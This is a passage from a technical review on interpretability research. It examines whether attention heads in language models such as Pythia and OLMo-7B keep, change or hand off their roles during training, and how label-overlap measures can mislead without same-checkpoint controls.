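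A role can also move from one head to another without affecting the model's predictions. Suppose heads A and B in one layer attend with the same pattern, and A writes through $(1-t)M$ while B writes through $tM$, for some write map $M$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the role passes from A to B but their combined output stays the same, so tracking accuracy alone would miss the move. Trott's timing results for previous-token heads would miss it too, because they include only each model's highest score.

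### Three ways to lose a label

Suppose head A has the label "copying" at one checkpoint but not at a later one. The table shows three possible reasons, using invented ablation damages in nats and a cutoff of 0.10.

| What happened | Head A, copying | Head A, ordering dates | Head B, copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A changed role | 0.40 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.40 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| The role moved to head B | 0.40 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.40 |
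| Head A's score crossed the cutoff | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.05 |

A researcher who follows only head A's copying label sees the same thing in every row. The researcher needs head A's scores on other roles to detect a change of role, and the copying scores of other heads to detect a move. The first two changes can happen together. The researcher can detect the third only by looking at the scores themselves.

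### The same-checkpoint control

Researchers often measure change by the overlap between two lists of heads. Suppose a researcher labels 20 heads at an early checkpoint and 20 at a late one, using new prompts each time, and 16 heads are on both lists. Together the lists contain 24 different heads, so the overlap is 16/24, or 0.67. The new prompts could explain some or all of the difference between the lists, so this overlap doesn't establish that four heads lost the role and four others gained it.

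Now suppose two draws of prompts at the early checkpoint also produce two lists of 20 that share 16 heads. The weights were identical both times, so new prompts are enough to lower the overlap to 0.67. An overlap of 0.67 between checkpoints is therefore not evidence that the model changed. If the lists from the two checkpoints shared only 10 heads, the overlap would be 0.33, and the model probably changed.

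A single repeat gives only a rough baseline. If pairs of draws share between 15 and 17 heads, their overlaps range from 0.60 to 0.74. The researcher should therefore repeat the draw several times at both checkpoints, in case the scores are noisier at one of them. Makou and colleagues compared conditions within one model this way, and the comparison works the same way between checkpoints.

Many researchers instead use the same prompts at every checkpoint. If the method has no other source of randomness, any difference between the lists must then come from the weights. But the weights change at every step, and a tiny change can push a score across its cutoff. A repeat draw is still useful because it shows how many labels change with new prompts. Comparing checkpoints only a few hundred steps apart shows how many labels change through ordinary fluctuations in training.

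### Answer-specific heads in OLMo-7B

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the lowest overlaps. The researchers followed the 1,024 heads of OLMo-7B, an openly released model, through 40 training checkpoints and the final version. Their prompts stated 160 facts from ten relations, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". For each token, they traced the prediction back through the network and recorded which heads contributed more than a set amount.

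A head counted as general if it contributed to more than 10 percent of tokens, averaged over all the facts. A relation-answer head passed the same cutoff on the answers to one relation, and an answer-specific head passed it on the answer to an individual fact. Each head got only the broadest label it qualified for.

The answer-specific heads of the final model had an overlap of only 0.2 with those of the last snapshot before it, but more than two-thirds of training took place between the two. The snapshot is from step 200,000 and the final model from step 651,581. If both lists had 99 heads, as the final model's did, an overlap of 0.2 would mean that they shared 33. Two random lists of that length would share about ten.

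A small change on one prompt can also change a head's label and look like a change of role. Answers are only a few tokens long, so contributing to a single answer token is enough to pass the 10 percent cutoff for that fact. In a relation with 17 facts and one-token answers, a head that contributes to one answer averages 0.06 for the relation and is answer-specific. If it contributes to a second, its average rises to 0.12 and it becomes a relation-answer head. If it instead stops contributing to the first, it becomes "deactivated". Hakimi and colleagues did find that heads often moved back and forth between answer-specific and deactivated.

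The overlaps compare each checkpoint with the final model, not with a second set of facts at the same checkpoint. We therefore can't tell from the figure of 0.2 whether heads changed roles or their scores just crossed the cutoff. OLMo's developers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps in the later part of training, so one could compare the final model with an almost identical one.

The lengths of the lists also limit overlap with the final model. The number of general heads rose from 94 to 233 during training, so even if all 94 early heads had kept the label, the overlap would have been 94/233, or 0.40. When a list grows this much, the share of early heads that keep their label is a better measure of stability.

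### From induction to function vectors

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) report what looks like heads changing role. They scored every head in seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints for induction and for carrying a function vector. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and their scores kept rising until the end of training.

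Many of the heads with the highest function-vector scores at the end of training had high induction scores earlier, some as high as those of the heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

The function-vector scores rise partly because the heads were chosen for their high final scores, and such heads will nearly always have had lower scores earlier. The high induction scores early in training are more informative, because the selection did not require them. The lack of changes in the opposite direction is not very surprising, since for the first 16,000 steps there were hardly any function-vector heads that could have turned into induction heads.

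Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. In the first, induction is a stepping stone to a more effective mechanism, and a head stops performing induction once that mechanism develops. In the second, the heads are polysemantic and perform both functions, and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. The researchers' main objection to the second explanation is that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores made the models much worse at learning from examples. This shows that some function-vector heads don't depend on induction, but it doesn't show that the heads that changed have stopped performing it.

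The final scores suggest that many of the heads that changed from induction to function vectors still do some induction. In most of Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models, the top 2 percent of heads for function vectors were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. A top-2-percent rule would not label these heads as induction heads, even though they score higher on induction than about nine-tenths of heads. A direct test would be to remove one of the changed heads from a late checkpoint and measure how much worse the model predicts repeated random tokens.

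Sampling error is a minor concern because each induction score is an average over 1,000 random sequences, and each function-vector score covers 37 tasks with 100 prompts per task. The comparison doesn't include a repeat at the same checkpoint, but it tracks scores rather than labels, so a small change near a cutoff would look small. A harder problem is that the function-vector score measures a head's effect on the model's answer, which also depends on later layers. The score can rise because those layers have learned to use what the head was already writing.

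### Subject–verb agreement in Pythia

The clearest example of a role moving between heads is from Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to carry the plural from "keys" to the end of the prompt so that it prefers "are" to "is". The researchers looked for the heads that carry it in Pythia 1B and in ten seeds of Pythia 410M. Each head's score is the smaller of two quantities:

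$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G} \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}$$

$G$ is the average lead, in log-probability, of the right verb form over the wrong one. $G_{\text{avg}}$ is that lead when the head's output is replaced with its average over many sentences. $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the lead when the head's output comes from the same sentence with "key" in place of "keys", and $G_{\text{other}}$ is the lead when the whole model runs on the "key" sentence.

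In the final version of Pythia 1B, $G$ was 3.48 and $G_{\text{other}}$ was −3.48. For head 7 in layer 13, $G_{\text{avg}}$ was 1.15 and $G_{\text{swap}}$ was −1.25, which gives a necessity of 67 percent and a sufficiency of 68 percent. This head had played almost no part early in training.

| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | 3.5% at most |
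| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

Accuracy changed much less over the same period, from 99 percent at step 2,000 to 95 percent at the end. Of the 21 most important neurons that register the subject's number at step 18,000, 18 were still among the most important at the end, but they now fed mainly into the head in layer 13. Yao and colleagues followed only this one role, so the scores don't show whether head 7 in layer 15 took on another.

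None of the 11 runs had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000. This is limited evidence of change because the third-place ranking is often unreliable. In Pythia 1B at step 2,000, the third-ranked head scored 7.2 percent and the next two scored 3.6 and 3.5 percent, so a new set of sentences might have changed the order. The comparison wasn't repeated with new sentences. A shift from 4 to 67 percent is convincing without a repeat because the scores are averages over 400 pairs of sentences and changed steadily across six checkpoints.

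The leading head is a better guide than the top three heads. It stayed the same in four of the ten seeds of Pythia 410M. Two of the six seeds in which it changed had sudden jumps in loss during training, and one of these lost much of its ability at agreement and had to relearn it. Of the eight seeds without such jumps, four kept the same leading head.

These results fit with earlier work by Tigges and colleagues (2024), who traced Pythia circuits for four tasks, including agreement. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, that work found that the algorithm stays the same during training, while its components and size can change. Pythia 1B carries the subject's number to the end of the prompt both early and late in training, but the early heads read it almost entirely from the subject, while the later head also reads it from the preposition that follows. Whether this is still the same algorithm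 depends on how finely we describe it, and the same is true of whether a single head keeps its role.

### The "ago" pattern in a two-layer model

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) give an earlier example in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. (A different Wang led the indirect-object study.) They trained a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLP blocks. At about step 8,500, head 0 in the first layer helped to predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By step 50,000, the end of training, head 0 in the second layer did this instead, although it had shown no earlier sign of involvement. The first-layer head still helped to predict "ago" at the end of words such as "Santiago" and "archipelago".

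The researchers found these patterns by ablating each head and examining the 1,000 tokens whose prediction worsened most. Because the list is limited to 1,000 tokens, a pattern can drop off it when the head becomes more important for something else, even if the head's effect on that pattern stays the same. This could explain why "years ago" disappeared from the first head's list, but it is less likely to explain why the pattern appeared on the second head's list.

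In the same model, head 7 in the first layer was responsible for one set of common phrases at step 8,500, but by the end of training it mattered mostly for closing brackets and quotation marks. Head 5 in the second layer also closes brackets. To test whether the two layers had begun to work together, Wang and colleagues altered only what head 5 received from a group of first-layer heads that included head 7. Late in training, this made the model worse at closing nested brackets but had little effect on simple ones. The first-layer heads had apparently switched from predicting phrases themselves to supplying information to the second layer.

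Wang and colleagues also followed the heads with a measure that doesn't require choosing roles in advance. It estimates how precisely a head's weights must be set to keep the loss low. When they grouped the heads by the shape of this measure's curve over training, the groups matched the types they had assigned from behaviour. The curve can show when a head is changing, but they still needed ablations to identify its new role. They also warn that nobody knows the true values for transformers, so they trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values.

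### Words with two meanings

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, compared checkpoints and also tested how far a head's role extends. They used phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", where the first word shows whether the lamb is food or an animal. They measured how well a model separates the two meanings by comparing the distances between its vectors for "lamb" in different sentences with people's ratings of how related the meanings were. In Pythia 14M, which has only 24 heads, performance rose sharply around steps 1,000 to 2,000. At about the same time, two heads in the third layer began attending from "lamb" to the word before it.

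A head that always attends to the previous word would show this pattern even if it had nothing to do with meaning, so Rivière and Trott ran three more tests at all 154 checkpoints.

| Test | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it attend to "marinated" more than it attends to preceding words in general? | At some checkpoints, but not at the end | Yes, including at the end |
| Does it still find the clue in "friendly sort of lamb"? | Yes | No, it mostly attends to "of" |
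| Does it find the clue when it is a verb, or a noun before an ambiguous verb? | Only briefly, for nouns | No |

The label "attends to a modifier before a noun" therefore fits head 1 better than "disambiguation head", and head 2 is close to a previous-token head. In Pythia 410M, several heads had a broader role. Head 14 in the first layer passed all three tests.

Rivière and Trott then disabled the query and key weights of the two heads in Pythia 14M at each checkpoint. Disabling head 1 did more harm early in training, and disabling head 2 did more harm later. They tentatively call this "passing the baton".

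The wider tests make it less clear what function moved from one head to the other. In the ablation sentences, the clue always comes immediately before the ambiguous word, so a head that finds modifiers and a head that looks one word back will both find it. In "friendly sort of lamb", only head 1 would find the clue, and it may have remained important for such phrases throughout training. The ablations can't show whether it did, because people had rated only the original sentences.

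For comparison, Rivière and Trott disabled two other heads in the same layer, and this did less harm. General damage to the layer is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison doesn't show how much the results would vary with new sentences at the same checkpoint. The smooth curves over 154 checkpoints don't show this either, because every point uses the same sentences.

In Pythia 410M, disabling the six heads that did best on the tests had about one-thirtieth of the effect it had in the small model. By the end of training, the effect in the later layers was no larger than that of disabling comparison heads. The larger model therefore did not depend most on the heads with the broadest role, perhaps because many of its other heads can do the same work.

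### Heads whose attention hardly varies

The strongest evidence for stability comes from *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* by Li, Tai and colleagues (2026; not the Li who led *CASS*). They wanted to reduce computation by giving some heads a fixed attention pattern partway through training. To find suitable heads, they measured how much each head's attention varied between texts and chose the quarter that varied least, which is 36 heads in a model with 144.

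They made this selection after a quarter of training and again at the halfway point. In each of three seeds, the two lists shared 30 or 31 heads, an overlap of 0.71 to 0.76. Two unrelated lists with the same number of heads from each layer would share about 13.

This chance baseline shows that the selection is far from random, but not whether the five or six heads that differed had really changed. Testing that requires the same-checkpoint control, because Li and colleagues scored the heads on only 32 texts, and a second draw of texts at the same checkpoint might have replaced just as many heads.

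A separate comparison suggests that some of the change was real. It correlated the ranking of heads at each checkpoint with the final ranking, using the same 128 texts throughout. The correlation was 0.87 to 0.90 a quarter of the way through training and 0.95 to 0.97 halfway through. If sampling error were the only cause of the differences, both checkpoints should have matched the final ranking about equally well.

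"Static" also describes only how a head attends. The selected heads tended to spread their attention widely, with 19 percent of it on the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41 percent for other heads in the same layers. A head can keep this pattern throughout training while the vectors it writes change completely.

The run was also short, covering about 2.5 billion tokens, or as many as a Pythia model is trained on in its first 1,200 steps. Yin and Steinhardt's function-vector heads appeared only at around step 16,000, and agreement in Pythia 1B moved to its final head between steps 8,000 and 18,000. Static heads may also stay the same over a run that long, but the study doesn't test this.
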